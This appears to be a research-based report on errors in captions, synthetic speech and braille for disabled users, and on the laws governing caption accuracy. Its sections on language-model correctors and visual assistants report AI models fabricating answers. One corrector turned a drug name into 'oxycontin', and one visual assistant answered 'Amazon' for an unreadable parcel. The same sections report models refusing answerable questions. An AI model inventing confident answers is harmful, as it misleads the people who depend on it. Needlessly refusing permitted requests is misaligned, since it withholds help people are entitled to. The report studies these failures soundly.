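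Most deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) readers can't check a marked word against the sound. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Berke and colleagues in which DHH readers found marks for uncertain words potentially useful but also distracting. According to Kuhn and colleagues, some of those readers tried the marks and preferred captions without them. In a later design project, *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), DHH students preferred red squiggly lines to plain underlining because they knew them from word processors. A familiar design may make the marks easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce false alarms.

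A mark is most useful when the reader can act on it. A patient who sees a line under "fifteen milligrams" can ask the doctor to write the number down. A student in a lecture usually can't interrupt 13 times a minute, and looking at the marks takes time away from reading.

### Correcting captions as they appear

In Kuhn and colleagues' live correction experiment, groups of three volunteers reduced the WER from 9.3% to 6.2%. The study had 75 hearing participants, of whom 60 corrected captions and 15 only watched the video. The volunteers also fixed 23% of the punctuation errors, although they had been told to ignore punctuation.

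The researchers tried four ways of dividing the work. In one, all three people corrected the same text at once. In another, they heard the audio with delays of 0, 10 and 20 seconds, so that later listeners could catch what earlier ones had missed. In the other two, people took turns correcting short passages, and in one of these a third person proofread 10 seconds behind. The average WER was between 5.8% and 6.5% in all four, with no significant difference, so the extra delay brought no clear benefit.

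To find out how much accuracy readers need, the researchers showed the same video to focus groups of 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The captions in its four parts had word error rates of 2.2%, 4.9%, 9.5% and 14.7%. Participants found the captions with the two lowest error rates significantly easier to understand than the other two. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the volunteers' rate of 6.2% is close to the range that readers rated well. That is plausible, but the focus groups never saw the volunteers' captions, so the study can't show how readers cope with a word that changes after they have read it, or whether the volunteers fixed the errors that mattered most.

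The focus groups valued human effort for its own sake. One participant said, "Mistakes made by written interpreters are forgivable." But correcting errors is tiring as well as distracting. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the volunteers averaged 44, compared with 13 for people who only watched. A university that wants live correction should therefore pay dedicated editors instead of asking classmates.

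### Teaching the software a voice

An ordinary correction fixes one caption, but the recogniser will probably make the same mistake the next time a deaf speaker says the word. *EvolveCaptions* describes a system that uses corrections to train the recogniser. For example, if the captions show "fok" and a hearing partner changes it to "fork", a language model writes a short phrase containing the word, such as "She picked up the fork from the table." The deaf speaker records the phrase, and the system uses the recording to adjust its copy of Whisper to that person's voice.

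Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing people tested the system with six hearing partners, reading five scripts aloud over about an hour. They recorded an average of five minutes of phrases, and their partners made about 72 corrections or marks per session. The word error rate fell for everyone between the first script and the last, by a median of 27%. People whose speech the software already recognised well gained little. A deaf woman improved the most, but her error rate only fell from over 100% to 63%, which is still far too high for usable captions.

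The system started with Whisper-base, one of the smaller Whisper models. A larger recogniser might have made fewer errors before any training, so the same five minutes of recording could improve it less. Scripted speech is also easier to caption than a conversation in which people interrupt each other. Still, the results suggest that a short recording can help, and eight of the 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were willing to record phrases several times a week.

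Some participants worried about how the system would store their voices. Others were uncomfortable when a partner's correction didn't match what they had said. An unnoticed mistake of this kind would misquote the speaker and train the software on the wrong text.

Custom word lists take less effort, and a few participants asked for them. A lecturer can add "entropy" or a guest speaker's name before class. Such lists helped with some names and technical terms in the 2023 lecture test. They can't help with words nobody expected, or with numbers and negations, which are already in every recogniser's vocabulary.

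### When a language model corrects the text

A language model can often predict the right word from the rest of a sentence. One training example from Hernandez and colleagues pairs the faulty transcript "How many rafelles" with the correct text, "How many refills". But a model that is given only the text cannot check its prediction against the audio.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted how many words Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired and how many it damaged. The new WER depends on both:

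new WER = old WER + (damaged words − repaired words + extra words) / N

N is the number of words in the reference transcript, and "extra words" is the increase in words that nobody said. If a model corrects five words but introduces errors in five others, the WER stays the same.

The researchers first had Gemini correct its own transcripts without the audio. It introduced at least one error into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had been perfect, depending on the set of recordings. When it also had the audio, it did so in 1% to 3%. In the transcript of one medical recording, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" when it had only the text.

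In another example, a correction made an existing error more dangerous. A doctor dictated "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and Whisper wrote "oxyconosol". Gemini, working without the audio, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The word was wrong before and after, so the WER didn't change. But a reader might have questioned "oxyconosol" because it isn't a word, and had less reason to question the name of a real drug. When Gemini had the audio, it wrote "oxiconazole".

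On 284 medical recordings, correcting Whisper's transcripts without the audio left the WER almost unchanged, at about 16%. With the audio, Gemini lowered it to 14.5% but introduced errors into 7% of the transcripts that had been perfect, though some of these errors were only differences in spelling. The instructions also differed between the two versions, so the audio may not explain the whole improvement. The results also depend on the model. Even with the audio, GPT Audio made the transcripts much worse on two of the three sets of recordings. Newer models may do better, but a lower WER alone wouldn't show that.

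Hernandez and colleagues trained a language model to correct transcripts of people with speech disabilities, using 130,000 pairs of faulty and correct transcripts. One version also received the speech recogniser's confidence scores and learned to focus on words with low scores. The table shows the word error rate (WER) before and after correction.

| Speech | No correction | Text only | Text and confidence scores |
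|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease, shared sentences | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Parkinson's disease, individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Dysarthria, from a separate collection | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

The large gain on shared sentences is probably misleading, because many people in the project read the same material and the model had probably seen much of the correct wording during training. In one case, correcting unfamiliar speech from text alone nearly doubled the errors. The model changed "Cub bear teased his papa" to "Cub bear asked his papa", perhaps because forms of "ask" were 61 times as common in its training data as forms of "tease".

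Confidence scores prevented most of this damage but produced only a small improvement, and the results depended on the settings. On Whisper's transcripts of the separate collection, one setting reduced the WER from 8.6% to 8.5%, while another raised it to 15.4%.

*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes another safeguard, a system that looks for errors before changing anything and then checks the model's answer. Wu, Kleiver and Jain (2024) give a language model both a human captioner's text and automatic captions to compare. Either approach could reduce how often the model invents text. For a prescription or a court hearing, though, the safest design would keep the original transcript and audio and show corrections only as suggestions.

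### Declining to answer

Sometimes an AI model should admit that it doesn't have enough evidence to answer. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, who often mentioned struggling to verify what an AI model told them.

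The team then wrote 882 questions about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the video. One of these was "What does this parcel say?", and one model answered "Amazon". The seven models scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on these unanswerable questions. LLaVA-Video scored highest on describing objects, at 78.2%, and lowest on unanswerable questions. Telling the models to express uncertainty either helped only a little or made them decline questions they could have answered.

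These were fairly small, freely available models, but more recent results are similar. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested 11 models on photographs, half of them paired with questions that couldn't be answered from the photograph. They first asked the models the questions directly, then asked them to judge whether each question was answerable.

| Models and instruction | Unanswerable questions rejected | Answerable questions rejected |
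|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, asked directly | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Eight open models, asked to judge | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models, asked directly | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three closed models, asked to judge | 94.9% | 31.6% |

He and Chen chose difficult questions, and their photographs didn't come from blind users, so the percentages won't match everyday use. The trade-off between wrong answers and refusals still matters. *CoMet* (2026) notes that a wrong answer about a medication label could lead someone to take the wrong dose, while an unnecessary refusal could delay access to legible instructions. After a refusal, the person may have to take another photograph or find someone to help.

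Training can help a model decide when to answer. He and Chen found that the internal values of small models often distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the models answered both. Training one of the models to decide whether to answer before writing its response raised the share of correct decisions from 57% to 86%. In an interview for *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), Anders Søgaard, one of the Copenhagen researchers, argues that systems should signal uncertainty early enough for people to act on it.

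The findings apply most directly to photographs of braille, where shadows or a badly framed page can hide the dots. Asking for another photograph would be much safer than inventing a sentence. In speech recognition, the equivalent is a caption such as "[unclear]", which human transcribers already use. The image tests can't show how well a speech recogniser would judge when to use it, and the weak confidence scores suggest that it would often judge wrongly. Each unnecessary "[unclear]" would also remove a correct word from the captions of a live conversation.

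Teaching software to decline when evidence is missing is less useful for text-to-speech (TTS) and for translating print into braille, because the software has the complete text. It could still spell out an unfamiliar abbreviation or warn that it has no braille for a symbol. But this training wouldn't stop a neural voice from reading "1.5" as "fifteen", because no evidence is missing in that case.

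### Checks that users can make

If a screen reader's voice skips the decimal point in "1.5 mg", a blind person can usually catch the error by having the text read one character at a time. Many screen readers can also replace similar-sounding letters with words such as "bravo" and "delta". A braille display provides another check because it bypasses the voice. None of these methods helps if the text itself is wrong, as when an AI tool has misread a medicine label.

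Switching to uncontracted braille avoids mistakes in contractions. "Chemotherapy" is spelled out letter by letter, and a missing sign can no longer turn "BLV" into "BLINDV". But the reader has more cells to read, and uncontracted braille can't restore a lost superscript or correct the wrong strength on a medicine box. Translating the braille back into print to check it can also miss errors.

Caption readers can ask the speaker to type a dose, date or address. Asking the speaker to repeat it is less reliable, because the recogniser may make the same mistake again. A question whose answer would expose the error is better than a request to repeat. If the captions give the clinic's closing time as nine, the patient could ask, "So I can come at eight?"

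Users have no reason to suspect a believable error, so it makes sense to confirm certain details every time, particularly doses, dates, amounts of money and negations. This checking takes effort that hearing and sighted people rarely have to make. Few studies seem to have measured how often it catches real errors.

### Who should do the checking?

Someone who has the original can usually check the output more easily than the person who depends on it. A receptionist can correct a wrong closing time in the captions if she can see them, and a medicine company can have a braille reader check the strength on the box against the approved one before it prints thousands of boxes.

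*EvolveCaptions* uses the term "collective access" for sharing this work among everyone in a conversation. All six hearing participants found correcting captions manageable, and most said they would be more willing to do it in lectures and meetings than in casual conversation. Four would do it only for people they knew well. Seven of the DHH participants would be comfortable asking anyone in a meeting to help, while four would rather ask people who understood their speech. Relying on favours would therefore leave some people without help, especially among strangers.

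Employers, universities and hospitals choose the software and can pay for an editor or proofreader, so they should be responsible for routine checking. The disabled person should still have the final say over corrections to their own words. If a colleague edits the caption of something a deaf employee said, the employee needs to be able to see and reverse the change before the text goes into the minutes.

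## What accuracy do laws and standards require?

Most laws that require captions don't set an accuracy level. The main exception is Canada, where live English captions on television must score at least 98 on NER, a measure in which trained evaluators grade each error by its severity. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have no equivalent, and none of these places appears to have a legal limit on the error rate for synthetic speech or braille.

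| Rules for | Minimum score, live captions | Who checks accuracy | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American television | None | Mainly viewers, by complaining | Action plan, then a fine |
| American state and local government websites | None | Mainly the people who use them | Lawsuit |
| Canadian television in English | NER of 98 | Evaluators who score samples for broadcasters | Action by the regulator |
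| British television | None | Mainly broadcasters | Fine for captioning too few programmes |

### Captions on websites

Laws about websites usually rely on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). WCAG has three levels, A, AA and AAA, and most laws adopt AA, which includes everything in A. According to W3C's *Captions/Subtitles*, recorded video with sound needs captions at Level A, and live video needs them at Level AA. Neither requirement sets a numerical threshold for accuracy.

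WCAG is more specific about what captions must contain. They have to identify speakers and include any sounds viewers need to understand the video. W3C's *Captions (Prerecorded)* lists missing dialogue and missing important sound effects as failures. Captions with a word error rate (WER) of zero could therefore fail for leaving out "[fire alarm]". But WCAG offers no way to decide whether three wrong words in a thousand are too many.

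W3C's advice is much stricter. It says automatic captions don't meet accessibility requirements "unless they are confirmed to be fully accurate", and one reason it gives is that a missing "not" can reverse the meaning. If a county posted a recording of a council meeting with automatic captions, someone would have to find and correct hundreds of errors in each hour of speech, even at a low WER. However, the quoted sentence comes from an advice page, not the guidelines themselves, so a court might not treat it as binding.

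Live captions appear before anyone can check them. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.2.4 Captions (Live) (Level AA)* does not rule out automatic captions for live video or give an acceptable error rate. The criterion is meant for broadcasts, such as a streamed lecture, not for video calls between individuals. If a call needs captions, the host or the callers are responsible for them, not the app's maker. Disability laws may still require an employer to provide captions for a job interview.

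A future version might be more precise, but W3C (2026) still listed WCAG 3.0 as a working draft in September.

### American television

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted what it called "non-quantitative" standards in 2014. FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014) names four qualities that captions must have:

- **Accuracy:** the captions match the spoken words, with correct spelling and numbers, and identify speakers, music and sounds.
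- **Synchronicity:** they appear at the same time as the speech, as far as possible, and stay long enough to read.
- **Completeness:** they run from the beginning of the programme to the end.
- **Placement:** they don't cover faces, headlines or other important parts of the picture.

These standards cover much that WER doesn't measure. They are also stricter than NER about paraphrasing, which the FCC accepts only when there isn't time to caption every word.

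The FCC allows only trivial errors in captions for recorded programmes. For live programmes, it judges each complaint separately, considering how understandable the captions were and how much the errors prevented viewers from following the programme. A programme recorded less than 24 hours before its first broadcast counts as live.

The 2014 order does include a formula, in a list of best practices for captioning companies:

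accuracy = (words in the programme − errors) / words in the programme × 100

A programme with 7,000 words and 70 errors is 99% accurate. The order leaves each company to set its own minimum accuracy and, like WER, gives every error the same weight.

Enforcement depends mostly on viewers' complaints. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a viewer has 60 days to complain to the FCC or to the company that delivers the channel. A complaint to the FCC must give the programme, the date and time, and details of the problem. The company then has 30 days to investigate and reply. If the programme's supplier is at fault, the supplier gets another 30 days.

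If the FCC finds a pattern of poor captions, it first asks the company what it has done about them. If there is further evidence of a pattern, the company must submit a written action plan, carry out spot checks and report back after 180 days. The FCC normally considers a fine only after these steps, although it can skip them for systemic or deliberate violations. Viewers can't sue under these rules.

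A complaints system can catch garbled, late or missing captions, but not a believable mistake that no viewer notices.

In 2016, the FCC also adopted a requirement that programme suppliers certify each year that their captions comply. Ten years later, suppliers still weren't filing because the FCC's website wasn't ready to accept the forms. The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026), an order adopted in August, exempts many suppliers from filing if their channel or network files for them, but leaves the quality standards unchanged.

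### American government websites

In 2024, the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 Level AA for the websites and apps of state and local governments, including public schools and universities. The first deadline was April 24, 2026. Four days before it, the Department of Justice (2026) issued an interim rule that gave everyone another year:

| Government body | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
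| Population of 50,000 or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Smaller population, or a special district | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |

The Department had concluded that governments lacked the staff and technology to comply in time. In 2024 it had expected better tools to help, but it now found that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". It also worried about lawsuits. Unlike television viewers, people who can't use a government website can sue, and a court can order changes and award legal fees. A government can defend itself by showing that compliance would be an undue burden.

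Accessibility organisations had opposed any delay. They told the government that many colleges had already made progress, and that even complex learning technology can be accessible if designers plan for it from the start. One disability organisation argued that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of consultation.

The Department of Justice estimates that the delay will save governments $2.775 billion over ten years, after discounting future costs. By its figures, about $1.0 billion comes from paying start-up costs a year later. The other $1.7 billion comes from avoiding a year of running costs while government websites don't yet have to comply. The Department couldn't estimate how much the delay would harm disabled people, so the savings aren't enough to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. The figures cover all web accessibility, not just captions.

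The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a similar rule for organisations that receive its funding, such as hospitals. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave them all an extra year to comply, moving the deadline for those with at least 15 employees from May 11, 2026 to May 2027. The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026) opposed the extension.

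The requirements may also change, since the Justice Department plans further rulemaking on the substance of its rule and may propose amendments before the new deadlines. If it proposes none and finds no reason for another delay, it expects to apply the rule as it stands. In the meantime, governments still have a general duty under the Americans with Disabilities Act to make their online services accessible.

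### Canada, Britain and the European Union

In 2012, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, required live English captions to be 95% accurate, using a word-for-word comparison much like WER. Broadcasters said they couldn't meet the target consistently, partly because it counted harmless paraphrases as errors. The CRTC withdrew it in 2016 while a working group of broadcasters, captioners and caption users tried NER, and in 2019 the CRTC adopted the NER score of 98. It also limits the average delay of live captions to six seconds over a programme.

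Broadcasters must have samples of their live programmes scored, which can reveal errors even when no one complains. But a sample can miss a serious error, and a long programme can pass despite containing one.

The British regulator, Ofcom, used NER in its study of live captions between 2013 and 2015 but didn't make the pass mark a legal minimum. Its binding targets set how many programmes must have subtitles, not how accurate the subtitles must be. When a technical failure in 2021 left Channel 4 without subtitles for weeks, Ofcom found the broadcaster in breach because only about 85% of its programme hours on one satellite service had them, instead of the required 90%. The Media Act 2024 extends this approach to large streaming services, which will eventually have to subtitle 80% of their catalogues.

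The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to many products and services, including e-books, online shops and banking. Services that give people access to television must pass on subtitles in full, in sync and with "adequate quality for accurate display". This requirement mainly concerns whether the subtitles reach the screen intact, so a service can display them accurately even if a speech recogniser has already changed "two" to "ten". Each member state sets its own penalties.

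### Phone calls and synthetic speech

The FCC has come closer to numerical standards for phone calls than for television. Captioned telephone services show users what the other person is saying, and a public fund pays the companies that provide them. These services began in 2004, but MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) still found no well-defined industry measures of their quality. The FCC's *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021) proposed measuring accuracy and delay, and the agency was still developing the standards in 2026.

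In a proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the FCC asked for comments on how to measure the accuracy, clarity, naturalness and delay of synthetic speech in a relay service. A person with a hearing or speech disability types, and a human operator or a synthetic voice reads the words to the other caller. Human operators have to speak clearly, but there is no numerical standard for the synthetic voice.

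One option in the proposal is for panels of listeners to test the voices. This would avoid the main weakness of round-trip tests, in which the speech recogniser can hide the voice's mistakes. Listeners would be particularly useful here because a deaf user can't hear the voice read "1.5" as "fifteen". The FCC also asked whether to withhold or reduce payment when a service performs badly, which could be a stronger incentive than an occasional complaint.

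Elsewhere, the rules mainly require that speech be available. American standards for cash machines require spoken instructions and allow a synthetic voice, but they don't limit how often it may misread an amount. WCAG requires websites to provide text that a screen reader can process and to identify the text's language, which helps the software choose the right pronunciation rules. Another WCAG criterion covers words whose meaning is unclear without their pronunciation, but it is Level AAA, which most laws don't adopt. The user's own software supplies the voice, so it can mispronounce text even on a website that fully complies.

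### Braille

The American standards for signs specify the size of braille dots to a tenth of a millimetre and require contracted braille. They set no permitted error rate, presumably because a single error, such as a wrong room number, makes a sign wrong. European and British law requires a medicine's name to appear in braille on its box. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, treats a wrong strength in the braille as a defect, as it did with the 500 mg Keppra packs. In effect, no error is acceptable, although faulty boxes have reached patients.

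Braille authorities define correct braille through codes and formatting guidelines, and leave the checking to transcribers and proofreaders. Schools and other buyers can require that these people be certified. The American certificate comes closest to a numerical standard because it limits how many errors a candidate can make. But it tests each person only once, so a school still needs someone to proofread a science worksheet to know whether it is correct.

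### The dispute over numerical targets

Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) organisations first petitioned the FCC for caption quality standards in 2004. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), advocacy groups proposed 98% accuracy for live captions and 100% for recorded ones, with some allowance for trivial errors. They also wanted recorded captions to appear within a tenth of a second of the sound. The FCC received complaints from hundreds of people about garbled, late and incomplete captions. It agreed that the market alone had not ensured good captions, but chose the four qualities rather than a numerical standard.

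The organisations petitioned the FCC again in 2019. TDI, which campaigns for DHH people's access to communications, says viewers routinely report serious problems with live captions, including on local news, sport and weather. This time, the petitioners asked for measures that would work for any captioning technology and for a ruling on the use of automatic speech recognition (ASR). *FCC Seeks Comment on Petition Filed Pertaining To Live Closed Captioning*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, summarises their argument that best practices written for stenographers and newsroom scripts no longer work. Without a common measure, neither viewers nor the FCC can easily tell whether switching to ASR has made a broadcaster's captions better or worse.

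The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) replied that the existing standards, best practices and compliance programme "have yielded high-quality captions", as TV Technology's *NAB* reports. It saw no evidence to justify a new approach. The later Gallaudet study makes this hard to accept, because few of its broadcast clips reached a NER score of 98 and viewers gave the captions mediocre ratings when they appeared with their usual delay.

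The same study shows why the petitioners' request is difficult to meet. None of the three scores it tested was neutral between human and automatic captions, and a WER target would favour the automatic ones. Even so, if the FCC had measured accuracy by WER, none of the automatic clips would have met the 98% target that advocates once proposed, and a target that nobody meets would give the FCC little help in deciding which broadcasters to pursue.

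Captioning companies have objected to using a single formula to measure caption quality. The National Court Reporters Association, which represents stenographers, petitioned the FCC on behalf of Caption Max, the National Captioning Institute, VITAC and WGBH. The JCR, the association's magazine, reports that they wanted each company to be able to develop and use its own formula. A company could then choose one that suits its work and doesn't count sensible paraphrases as errors. But if two companies both claimed 99% accuracy, a broadcaster wouldn't know whether they had measured it the same way. Even two WER figures may not be comparable if the companies normalised the text differently.

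Cost is also an obstacle, especially for NER, which needs trained evaluators. A small station could probably afford to have a few programmes a year scored, but not its whole output. For its study, Ofcom chose the samples, required broadcasters and their captioning companies to measure them, and had a team from the University of Roehampton check the results. This approach limits the regulator's costs and prevents broadcasters from picking their best programmes.

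People also need different things from captions. The FCC believes that most users of captioned telephones also hear some of the conversation, while most relay users depend entirely on the text, so it asked whether relay captions should meet a stricter accuracy standard. Television captions serve both groups. Viewers with some hearing can correct some errors by listening, but the Gallaudet study found that delay bothers them more.

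Canada limits the average caption delay to six seconds, so companies can't hold captions back for long to improve their accuracy. But a six-second delay could still lower viewers' ratings by more than one point out of seven, if they fell at the same rate as the Gallaudet viewers' ratings.
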